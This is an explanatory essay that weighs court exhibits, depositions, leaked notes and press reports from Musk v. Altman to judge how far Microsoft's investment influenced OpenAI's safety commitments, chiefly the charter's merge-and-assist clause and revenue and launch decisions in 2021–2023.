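# What court exhibits, leaks and whistleblower letters show about investor influence on safety at AI labs

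## The lawsuit, the leaks and what would count as investor influence

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, rely on investors, corporate parents and cloud companies for money and most of their computing power. These backers can affect a lab's decisions, such as how long it tests a model before release or how it responds when its safety staff object. Investor influence means any such effect, whether it comes through a contract, a request, or the lab guessing what its backers want and acting before they ask.

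Outsiders rarely see investors influence safety at AI labs. Most of what they know comes from the court papers in one lawsuit, Musk v. Altman, and the rest from leaked notes and memos, whistleblowers' letters and documents that watchdog groups have compiled. The lawsuit revealed far more about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its largest investor, Microsoft, than about any other lab and investor, so most of the evidence concerns those two companies, which may not be typical.

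### OpenAI's structure and Microsoft's stake

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, for the benefit of humanity and not for private gain. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors answer to the mission and may turn down revenue to serve it. But a nonprofit also cannot raise money by selling shares. By 2017 the founders expected to need billions of dollars, and they were arguing over how to raise the money and whether Musk should control any company they created to do so. Musk left the board in February 2018.

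In 2019 OpenAI put a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit, whose board kept control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, quotes a July 2019 email in which Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud computing than from any capped return.

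Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and received exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, plus a commercial licence to its technology. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which neither company disclosed until January 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion. The total is usually given as about $13 billion. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that it had "zero voting rights". It did have a contractual right to approve or block certain large changes to OpenAI.

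This arrangement left investors dependent on a board that owed them nothing. This became clear on 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, though he returned within days. Investors afterwards insisted to Altman that they did not want the board's actions to put their money at risk again, Fortune (2025) reported. In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalised, converting the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with ordinary shares whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held about 27 percent afterwards. The nonprofit still has a board, but by the spring of 2026 that board and the company's board had the same members except for one person, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

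### The course of Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in California state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a new one on 5 August 2024 in the federal U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An amended complaint in November added two plaintiffs, the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis and Musk's own AI company, xAI. By then the plaintiffs had twenty-six claims against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for immediate relief, as Local News Matters reported, but offered a fast trial on the core claims and paused the rest.

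In those core claims, Musk argued that the roughly $38 million he had given OpenAI created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for the purpose it was given for. He said Altman and Brockman broke that duty and enriched themselves when they moved OpenAI's staff and technology into a for-profit company, and he accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting them. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the gifts came with no such conditions, that Musk had favoured a for-profit structure so long as he controlled it, and that he now owned a competitor with an interest in holding OpenAI back.

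The lawyers questioned most of the main figures under oath during 2025. At a hearing on 7 January 2026, the judge said a jury would have to decide what Altman had promised (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026). Thousands of pages of evidence became public at about the same time. The journalist Alex Heath read them, and his *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) lists partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

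The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks, with more than twenty witnesses testifying over eleven days. It revealed little about how OpenAI made its safety decisions, because the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions on the subject. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that she said a federal court might one day try a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". She also barred Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher whom Musk's side had called as an expert, from using the word "extinction" in front of the jury.

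On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He could not sue over harm he suffered before a cut-off date, which was counted back from the date of filing and depended on the type of claim. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts the cut-off at August 2021 for the first of the three counts, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. Musk maintained that he understood what was going on only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal, but the jury did not accept this. The verdict was advisory, so the judge was free to depart from it. She instead dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft, from the bench the same day and adopted the verdict in a written order on 20 May.

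No court has ruled on the merits. The verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit or whether Microsoft had helped them. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, welcomed the result but acknowledged that it left the question of the mission open. The verdict has little effect on the value of the emails and testimony as evidence.

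Press accounts differ on how much Musk sought. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) and GeekWire report up to $134 billion, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reports up to $180 billion.

Musk immediately announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A losing party must normally wait to appeal until the trial court has resolved the whole case, and the frozen claims, which include antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, were still pending, as were OpenAI's counterclaims. On 19 May Musk therefore asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August 2026, she had not ruled on this request and Musk had filed no notice of appeal, according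 to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still described the appeal only as something Musk had said he would do. (The appeal that International Business Times Australia reported in July is in a different case, about xAI's trade secrets.) Any appeal may be hard to win, because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact and, as DW noted, the judge suggested that the timing of a lawsuit is a question of fact.

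On 1 July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, as mediator to seek a settlement of everything still in dispute. The talks are confidential. A settlement would probably end the release of new documents from this case, although Musk's companies have a separate antitrust suit against OpenAI in Texas, with a trial date of 15 March 2027.

### How a private email becomes a public exhibit

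Before an outsider can read an email between two executives, somebody has decided at each of several stages what to pass on.

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. It allowed Musk's lawyers to ask OpenAI and Microsoft for documents that bore on his claims. Lawyers on both sides typically negotiate whose mailboxes to search, for which years and with which search terms. Emails that fall outside those terms are not handed over, however interesting they might be.

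In the next step, called production, the company's own lawyers read what the search finds and hand over the relevant part. They may withhold confidential exchanges with lawyers about legal advice. At this point the email has gone only to the opposing side. Its lawyers may question the email's author about it in a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial that a court reporter transcribes and a camera often films. Court material is valuable in large part because a witness has to say under penalty of perjury whether the message is genuine and what it meant, though witnesses can still say that they do not remember.

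An email that a company hands over in a lawsuit does not automatically become public. Judges in commercial cases usually sign a confidentiality order that lets each company mark sensitive papers, which the other side may then use only for the lawsuit. Under the federal rules, most discovery material enters the court's files only when someone uses it, as when a lawyer attaches an email to a motion as an exhibit. Lawyers attach what helps their side. GeekWire cautioned that the documents it read were a partial record that Musk's side had selected to support his case. The depositions that came out in January 2026 were excerpts for the same reason.

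If the email is marked confidential, the party using it initially files it under seal, and the company that wants to keep it from the public has to justify that to the judge. Courts in the Ninth Circuit require "compelling reasons" when the motion is central to the case and accept a weaker justification for minor procedural motions. Often the document becomes public with some words blacked out. In one 2017 email from the case, the Microsoft executive Jason Zander told Nadella that a computing deal with OpenAI would cost too much. The public version includes his opinion, but his numbers are redacted.

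The judge decides which exhibits the jury may see at trial. On 25 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) saw no basis for admitting a group of five that included emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. The same order partly granted Musk's request to keep out evidence about xAI's business. The court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required lawyers to make each day's admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. An excluded exhibit may still be readable in the court's files if someone attached it to an earlier motion.

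Leaks happen outside this process, when someone with access gives a reporter a memo or a set of notes, or posts it, without permission. They can come from labs that nobody has sued, and they can appear within days, while litigation takes years. But no witness authenticates the document, so readers depend on the outlet's checks or the company's confirmation. The leaker also chooses the document and often the timing.

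In a whistleblower letter, a current or former employee tells a regulator, a legislator or the public what they saw. The letter is testimony rather than a record from the time, and its weight depends on whether the writer witnessed the events, how specific the account is, and whether other evidence supports it. The writer may run legal risks by speaking, which is some evidence of sincerity but not evidence that they witnessed the events themselves.

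Finally, watchdog groups compile collections from the other kinds of material, usually with commentary. These collections save readers weeks of work, but they rarely add new evidence, and three entries may all trace back to one email. It therefore makes sense to grade the underlying document rather than the compiler's summary.

### Right, pressure and effect

Suppose that a fictional lab, Alder, rents its computers from a fictional investor, Brightwater.

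Brightwater's contract allows it to cut off computing if Alder postpones a product by more than sixty days. That is a **right**, a formal power to influence the lab. The signed contract fully proves that the right exists, but not that Brightwater has ever threatened to use it or that anyone at Alder thinks about it.

Suppose Brightwater's chief executive now emails Alder's to ask for the new model in time for a June conference, although Alder's safety team wants four more weeks of testing. That is **pressure**, a recorded attempt to influence a decision. The email proves the attempt, but Alder may have ignored it. A backer can apply pressure without any formal power over release dates, and a lab that needs its next investment may take it very seriously.

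An **effect** is a safety decision that the evidence shows to have changed because of investor pressure. In this example, Alder's minutes would record that it had approved four weeks of testing, that managers cut them to one the day after the email arrived, and that they did so because of the conference. All three facts matter. If the minutes gave a rival's launch as the reason instead, Brightwater's email would still be pressure and the shortened test would still be worrying, but nobody could attribute the cut to the email. Timing alone is weak evidence, because labs have many other reasons to hurry.

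The decision must also concern safety, such as how long to test, when to release a risky model, what resources a safety team gets or who oversees these matters. A revenue target would count only if something connects it to such a decision. Influence can also make a lab more careful, as it would if Alder ran extra tests because Brightwater feared a scandal and insisted on them.

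## Microsoft's 2019 investment and the charter promise to assist a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a page of principles to guide its work. In July 2019 it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. The charter's promise to assist a rival conflicts with one term of that investment. The evidence for the conflict is unusually good because it comes from a participant's private notes, an OpenAI memo written in the month the deal was closing, and sworn testimony from a Microsoft executive.

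### The promise

The promise concerns the final stage of developing AGI, which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If two labs are close together at that stage, each has a reason to cut its safety testing, because the lab that stops to test may lose. OpenAI wrote in the charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The leading lab would then have more help and one fewer competitor, so it could take more time over safety testing.

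Suppose OpenAI's leaders judged that a careful rival had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. That would meet the charter's typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would then have to stop its competing work and negotiate how to help the rival, since the charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements".

OpenAI did not say who would estimate the rival's chances or decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, so if it wanted to keep competing, it could find fault with almost any candidate. It also did not say what assisting meant. The promise is usually called the merge-and-assist clause, but the word "merge" is not in the charter. Tech Brew, a business newsletter, takes the clause to mean that OpenAI would donate its resources to the rival. OpenAI could also lend researchers or share safety methods. A merger would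 help the most, because it would move staff, models and computing power to the leading lab and end the competition between the two.

### Amodei's account

Dario Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI when it negotiated the Microsoft deal. He is now chief executive of Anthropic, a rival lab he co-founded with former colleagues. While at OpenAI he kept notes on his dealings with Altman. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on the notes for a New Yorker article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?". Fortune (2026) reported that the two had investigated for a year and a half and obtained hundreds of pages of the notes.

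The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the magazine's passage on the 2019 deal. According to Farrow and Marantz, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the merge-and-assist clause first, and Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. The reporters write that the provision "had been added", which suggests that it entered the contract after Altman agreed to protect the clause.

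"Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. The promise to assist a rival takes up little of the charter, so he presumably thought that the other promises depended on it. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud, and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman directly that it was there. Altman told the magazine that he does not remember this.

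Farrow and Marantz said in *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios radio interview about the article, that they had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman. They also spoke to Altman himself, more than a dozen times by Farrow's count if the final fact-checking is included. Altman could therefore answer the allegations before publication, and the article includes his responses. Marantz said the other main set of documents, the memos Ilya Sutskever used to persuade the board to dismiss Altman in 2023, showed a pattern of behaviour but contained no single conclusive piece of evidence.

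The article was about Altman's honesty, and the reporters chose their episodes accordingly. They tell the merger story mainly as a case of Altman denying something that was written in front of him. Whether he denied it matters less for investor influence than whether Microsoft had the power.

There are reasons to read the notes with some care. Dario Amodei was already in conflict with Altman, and the conflict got worse. Some months after the deal, according to the notes, Altman accused him and Daniela Amodei of plotting a coup (Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior"). Both left in 2020. Dario wrote in the notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. The public has also seen only the parts of the notes that reporters quoted or summarised. The magazine introduces his remark about 80 percent of the charter with the word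 "recalled", so he may have made it well after June 2019. Even so, he took part in the events and wrote notes while he still worked at OpenAI, and he claims that a colleague saw the provision too.

### The June 2019 memo

An internal OpenAI memo that came out in Musk's lawsuit supports Amodei's account of the provision. The memo is dated June 2019, the month in which Amodei says he found the provision, and GeekWire reported on it about three months before the New Yorker article appeared. According to the memo, Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, distributions of money to the partners, and any merger or dissolution.

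A Major Decision needed a majority vote of the limited partners, the investors who put money into the capped-profit company but did not run it. Each partner's vote counted in proportion to its contribution, and Microsoft held 85 percent of the total.

If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the contributions, the total was about $1.18 billion, and the other limited partners had together contributed about $176 million. Even if all of them had voted for a merger, their 15 percent would not have been a majority. Microsoft alone could have supplied the partners' approval.

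Microsoft's veto did not depend on the exact figures. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later testified that OpenAI told him in 2018 that it was raising $500 million for its new structure. If the other investors had contributed all of that, Microsoft would still have held two-thirds of the votes. They would have had to match its $1 billion to take away its veto. Instead, Microsoft's share grew as it invested more. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's Michael Wetter acknowledged at the trial that the company had at one point contributed 98 percent of the capital, and that it held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions.

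The nonprofit's board needed Microsoft's agreement to merge OpenAI into another lab, even if the charter required the merger. Before these papers came out, press accounts gave a simpler picture. In March 2025 Fortune wrote, correctly, that investors in the capped-profit company "had no voting rights over OpenAI's management decisions". Microsoft could not vote on whom to hire, what to research or when to release a model. But Fortune's description left out the short list of decisions that the board could not carry out without the investors, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the board was free to make such a merger on its own.

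The memo supports Amodei's claim that the power existed, and its date fits his account. It is also harder to believe that OpenAI's leadership as a whole was unaware of the term, because someone at the company had written it down that month. The memo is not evidence that Altman promised to protect the clause, that anyone added the provision late, or that Altman denied that it existed. Those claims still rest on Amodei's notes and on what the reporters could confirm through interviews.

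### What Microsoft wanted from the deal

Large investors commonly ask for the right to approve mergers. A merger can change what their stake is worth or give a competitor control of the company, and an investor without a board seat has few other protections. Nothing in the published papers suggests that Microsoft's negotiators had the charter in mind, so the provision may have been routine drafting that happened to conflict with the charter's unusual promise to assist a rival.

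Microsoft invested to catch up with Google, which does suggest how it might have used the right. In June 2019 Scott and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo, separate from OpenAI's memo of the same month, asking it to approve the $1 billion. According to GeekWire, Scott warned in the memo that Google had pulled ahead by using its own infrastructure for training AI, and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. That month he also wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between the two companies.

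If Google had come close to AGI first, which was a plausible guess in 2019, the charter would have committed OpenAI to stop competing and help, provided that OpenAI regarded Google as safety-conscious. Microsoft would have had to approve the merger of its main AI partner into the competitor that its investment was meant to help it catch, and it is hard to imagine Microsoft doing so willingly. However, OpenAI might never have asked. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Google had been "the bad guy" in the pitch for founding OpenAI, so OpenAI's leaders could easily have decided that Google did not qualify.

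Hood's sceptical email of 14 July 2019 about the profit cap adds a financial reason. She noted that the cap was larger than "90% of public companies", and she expected most of Microsoft's gain to come from cloud revenue, which was not capped. That revenue depended on OpenAI continuing to train and sell large models, and the merge-and-assist clause would have required it to stop doing so, at least as a competitor.

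OpenAI had promised in its charter to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" that could compromise broad benefit. The 2019 deal gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, a strong interest in the company continuing to compete and a veto over the most complete way for it to stop.

Hood's email is weaker evidence of pressure than it may look. She ended her remark on the cap with "that is Sam's call on his cap". She was commenting on a limit OpenAI had chosen, and the email contains no demand to raise it. Later figures support her view of the cap's size. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft set a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, roughly a sevenfold return, in planning documents from early 2023. The target covers Microsoft's later investments as well as its first $1 billion.

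### Scott's email about the donors

Musk's lawyers put more weight on an earlier message. On 7 March 2018, after learning that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, Scott wrote to Nadella and others, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could then build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's side presented this as proof that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission and invested anyway.

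At the trial in May 2026, Scott gave the email a narrower meaning. He said he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue the commercial plans it was pitching, and that he feared the talks would be "a big distraction". He said the donor he had in mind was not Musk but his friend Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, by his account, he learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman knew about the plans and supported them, and was investing in the new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board.

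The cross-examination weakened part of this. Scott had testified that when he wrote the email he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology openly. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier message in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it. Asked whether Microsoft had checked the deal for compliance with nonprofit law, he said that he did not know and that others had handled the legal work. Microsoft says it relied on OpenAI's contractual assurances that the partnership would not violate anyone else's rights.

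The email shows that a senior Microsoft executive saw a tension between OpenAI's origins and its commercial plans more than a year before the deal. But he was worried about openness and profit, and the passages that either side relied on do not mention safety. He also wrote the email a month before OpenAI published the charter, so it cannot show what Microsoft knew about the merge-and-assist clause.

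### What the veto left of the clause

OpenAI could still have kept its promise despite Microsoft's right. It could have stopped training competing models, published its safety research or sent people to work with the leading lab, and none of these appears among the Major Decisions that GeekWire lists. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing, so even help that needed no formal approval could have put that support at risk. If OpenAI had wanted to dissolve itself and let its staff join the rival, it would have needed Microsoft's consent.

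Another term of the partnership limited Microsoft's influence. According to Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the term's wording on OpenAI's website, it voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. The companies dropped it in April 2026. The term denied Microsoft control of AGI itself, at least on paper, but it would not have protected the merge-and-assist clause. That clause was meant to apply while a rival was still up to two years from success, when Microsoft's commercial rights and its veto would both have been in force.

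OpenAI kept citing the promise after the deal. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed the clause and the profit cap among the features of OpenAI's structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Microsoft had by then held its approval rights for almost four years. The clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer statements are looser. In *Our principles*, which OpenAI published the day before the trial opened, Altman (2026) expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not promise to stop competing.

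Farrow and Marantz suggest that OpenAI may already have passed the point at which the clause should apply. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid climb towards systems far more capable than people, and the reporters say this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to start working with other companies. Their reading stretches the clause a little, because it applies when a particular rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and Altman was describing the whole field. No published document links Microsoft's veto to OpenAI's decision to keep competing, and the company had plenty of its own reasons to continue.

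One could also argue that the harm was done at the signing. If Altman had agreed to preserve the clause, and OpenAI then, to get $1 billion, accepted a term that undercut it, an investor's money had already weakened a safety commitment. Amodei evidently saw it this way. The argument depends on two facts missing from the record. The first is that Microsoft asked for the merger provision, or that OpenAI offered it to please Microsoft. The second is that the people who accepted the provision understood what it did to the clause. Drafts of the 2019 agreement could settle the first if they became public.

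Microsoft has exercised its approval rights, most importantly over the 2025 recapitalisation, and Wetter testified that it has never rejected a request. His testimony covers only the requests OpenAI made, and a company seldom asks for something it expects its main backer to refuse. The documents establish Microsoft's approval rights, but no exhibit, leak or witness has so far revealed a merger that OpenAI wanted under the clause and gave up because of Microsoft.

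## Revenue targets and launch dates, 2021 to 2023

Microsoft's approval rights did not cover what OpenAI sold or when, but OpenAI needed new money every year or two, and Microsoft could decline to provide it. Several exhibits from Musk v. Altman show how that need affected OpenAI's commercial plans between early 2021 and early 2023. They are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders worked hard to make money for Microsoft, but much weaker evidence that safety work suffered.

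### Altman's email of February 2021

In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". GeekWire found that in October Microsoft executives discussed the perception that their company was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and that Nadella said they needed to consider Musk's perspective.

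Four months later the two companies were negotiating a new investment. Altman emailed Microsoft's team that OpenAI wanted "to do everything we can to make you all commercially successful" and that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", the outline of the deal's main proposed terms. He wrote that he hoped to earn Microsoft "a bunch of money" quickly and wanted its executives to be keen to invest soon. The companies closed the deal for up to $2 billion in March.

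The email is evidence of a lab trying to please its backer, which counts as investor influence, but it contains only Altman's offer and does not show what Microsoft had asked for. Altman also wanted $2 billion, and people seeking that much from an investor usually say the investor will do well. GeekWire does not say which terms he was willing to change. Giving Microsoft a larger share of revenue might not have affected safety, but giving it earlier access to unfinished models could have affected safety directly.

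### The $100 million target

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach this figure to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. In her deposition, Murati confirmed that Altman told her the goal was important "to receive Microsoft's continued investments". According to GeekWire, OpenAI responded by expanding its sales and marketing team and building a business serving large companies.

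This account reached the public through several people. Nadella and Scott reportedly told Altman, who told the staff. Murati heard it from Altman herself and wrote it down at the time, and lawyers questioned her about it under oath about three years later. The evidence for these later steps is solid, and she had little to gain from inventing a sales target.

It is unclear whether Microsoft set the condition as Altman described it. Nadella and Scott may have done so, or they may have asked for some sign that businesses would pay for OpenAI's technology, which Altman may have turned into a number. OpenAI may also have proposed the number in its own pitch. Altman had a reason to make the condition sound firm, because employees who think $10 billion depends on a target will try harder to reach it.

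Murati's other testimony makes this harder to judge. In the deposition video that jurors saw in May 2026, she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If she is right, Altman's word is poor evidence of what Microsoft said. An email in which Nadella or Scott mentioned the $100 million would settle the question, but GeekWire quotes none, and Microsoft declined to comment on the documents.

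The condition is plausible, though. The target makes more sense as a test of whether customers existed than as a way for Microsoft to recover its money, since it was only 1 percent of the possible investment. Nadella also had to persuade colleagues. He testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so backing OpenAI meant diverting scarce computing power from Microsoft's own AI teams.

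Microsoft probably pressed OpenAI to raise revenue in 2022, although the only evidence of the exact condition it set is Murati's record of what Altman said. Altman's staff acted on what he told them, so OpenAI's commercial plans changed in response even if he exaggerated, but hiring salespeople is not a safety decision.

### ChatGPT's launch and the first subscriptions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the $10 billion investment was under negotiation. The board had no advance notice. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then directors, testified that they found out from Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner said she was not surprised, but thought it showed that OpenAI's processes for decisions affecting its mission were inadequate. Shivon Zilis, also a director then, testified that the board "voiced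 extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Altman responded that ChatGPT was a "research preview" built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release.

All three directors have some stake in the dispute. Toner and McCauley later voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But Altman does not really contest the main fact, that OpenAI launched its most important product without telling the people responsible for keeping it to its mission.

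The revenue target does not explain the timing of ChatGPT's launch well. OpenAI did not charge for ChatGPT until February 2023, so subscriptions could not have added to revenue in 2022. A popular product might still have helped OpenAI in its negotiations with Microsoft, but no published message connects the launch date with those talks.

The messages about charging for ChatGPT are more direct. In mid-January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start its paid subscription. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month but said they could be flexible. He wrote that the only real reason to rush was that "we are just so out of capacity" and users were having a bad experience, and he asked whether Nadella had a preference. Gizmodo's *Document Disclosures Reveal Microsoft’s Influence as OpenAI Became a Revenue-Crazed Behemoth* gives the fuller reply, in which Nadella promised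 to think about it but added that "getting this in place sooner is best".

Two weeks later Nadella asked how many subscribers ChatGPT had gained, apparently believing the subscription was already on sale. Altman answered that legal issues had delayed it. He added that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI could serve, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The subscription, ChatGPT Plus, went on sale on 1 February at $20 a month.

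This is mild pressure. Altman invited the opinion, and Nadella gave it in one sentence. OpenAI had already planned to start charging at the end of January and missed that date by a day because of the legal issues. Nadella's preference therefore made no visible difference. The decision was also about when to charge for a chatbot that millions were already using. The texts show how closely Microsoft's chief executive was following a product decision at a company where Microsoft had no board seat, and how readily Altman asked for his view.

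### What Microsoft hoped to gain

Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, used two further documents to question Nadella on 11 May 2026. The earlier one was an email Nadella wrote in April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest the $10 billion. According to GeekWire, which followed the testimony on the court's audio stream, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft supplied the operating system for IBM's personal computers in the 1980s and later became more powerful than IBM in that market.

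On the stand he called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI and becoming heavily dependent on it. He wanted Microsoft to have access to whatever intellectual property the partnership produced and to keep building its own expertise. The email explains why Microsoft would want a hold over OpenAI's technology, but it does not concern release dates or testing. The worry in it is that OpenAI would become too successful without Microsoft, which is different from wanting OpenAI to move faster.

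In the other document, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, company president Brad Smith gave the $92 billion figure for the return on its $13 billion investment. A footnote showed a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, which would roughly double the return to about $190 billion after four years.

Nadella confirmed the figures but said that the return could just as easily have been zero. According to Bloomberg, he told the jury that the investments had "worked out well because we took the risk". His answer is compatible with the projection. If the only possible outcomes had been $92 billion and nothing, a 14 percent chance of success would have been enough for Microsoft to break even on average. Microsoft's 27 percent stake was worth $135 billion on paper at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. The Information reported in a 2026 episode, *OpenAI to Save $97B in Microsoft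 Deal*, that Microsoft had already doubled its $13 billion.

Nadella's answer concerns whether Microsoft deserved its profit, which mattered to Musk's claims, but it has little to do with whether Microsoft's expectations affected OpenAI. The memo is strong evidence that Microsoft had a motive to pressure OpenAI, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft did so. Smith wrote it for Microsoft's own directors, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI's managers saw it or felt bound by it. Bloomberg describes the $92 billion as a target, which managers might push a partner to help them meet. GeekWire describes it as a projection, which may only have been an argument for approving the deal.

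### From revenue to weaker safety work

Under revenue pressure, managers might cut testing short to meet a launch date, release a product with a fault they would otherwise have fixed, or move engineers from safety research to products. Perhaps most likely, safety research could lose computing power, because OpenAI had so little to spare in early 2023 and any machine serving subscribers was unavailable for research.

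To show that Microsoft's money affected safety at OpenAI, an outsider would need something like a test schedule or a safety team's computing budget, a later version that OpenAI had cut, and a record linking the cut to the money. None of the revenue exhibits that GeekWire and Gizmodo describe shows OpenAI shortening or dropping a safety step. The closest testimony comes from Murati, who said Altman wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts this testimony but does not link it to revenue.

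Musk's lawyers were arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its mission for money, so they had good reason to publish any document showing that OpenAI skipped a safety test to satisfy Microsoft. They could have attached one to a motion in January 2026, months before the judge kept most discussion of AI safety out of the trial. They did not, which is some evidence that there was no blatant case. But they were suing over a charitable trust and may never have requested testing schedules or staffing plans. Managers who quietly give a safety team fewer computers also seldom explain it in an email to an investor.

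Proving that there was a cut would not establish what caused it. OpenAI had its own reasons to want revenue, since it was short of computers and wanted to train larger models. Its interest in revenue has also outlasted its dependence on Microsoft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, reported in December that a memo by Greg Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, which presumably means that money counts for more the sooner it arrives. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027, so future shareholders could be influencing it in Microsoft's place. Still, its continued interest in revenue makes it less likely that Microsoft alone explains what OpenAI did in 2022.

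### The reply that OpenAI needed the money

OpenAI's main defence is that it could not have pursued its mission without large investments. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of "grossly misrepresenting the written record" and quotes his own court filing, in which he acknowledges that the founders worried in 2017 that donations would not pay for AGI.

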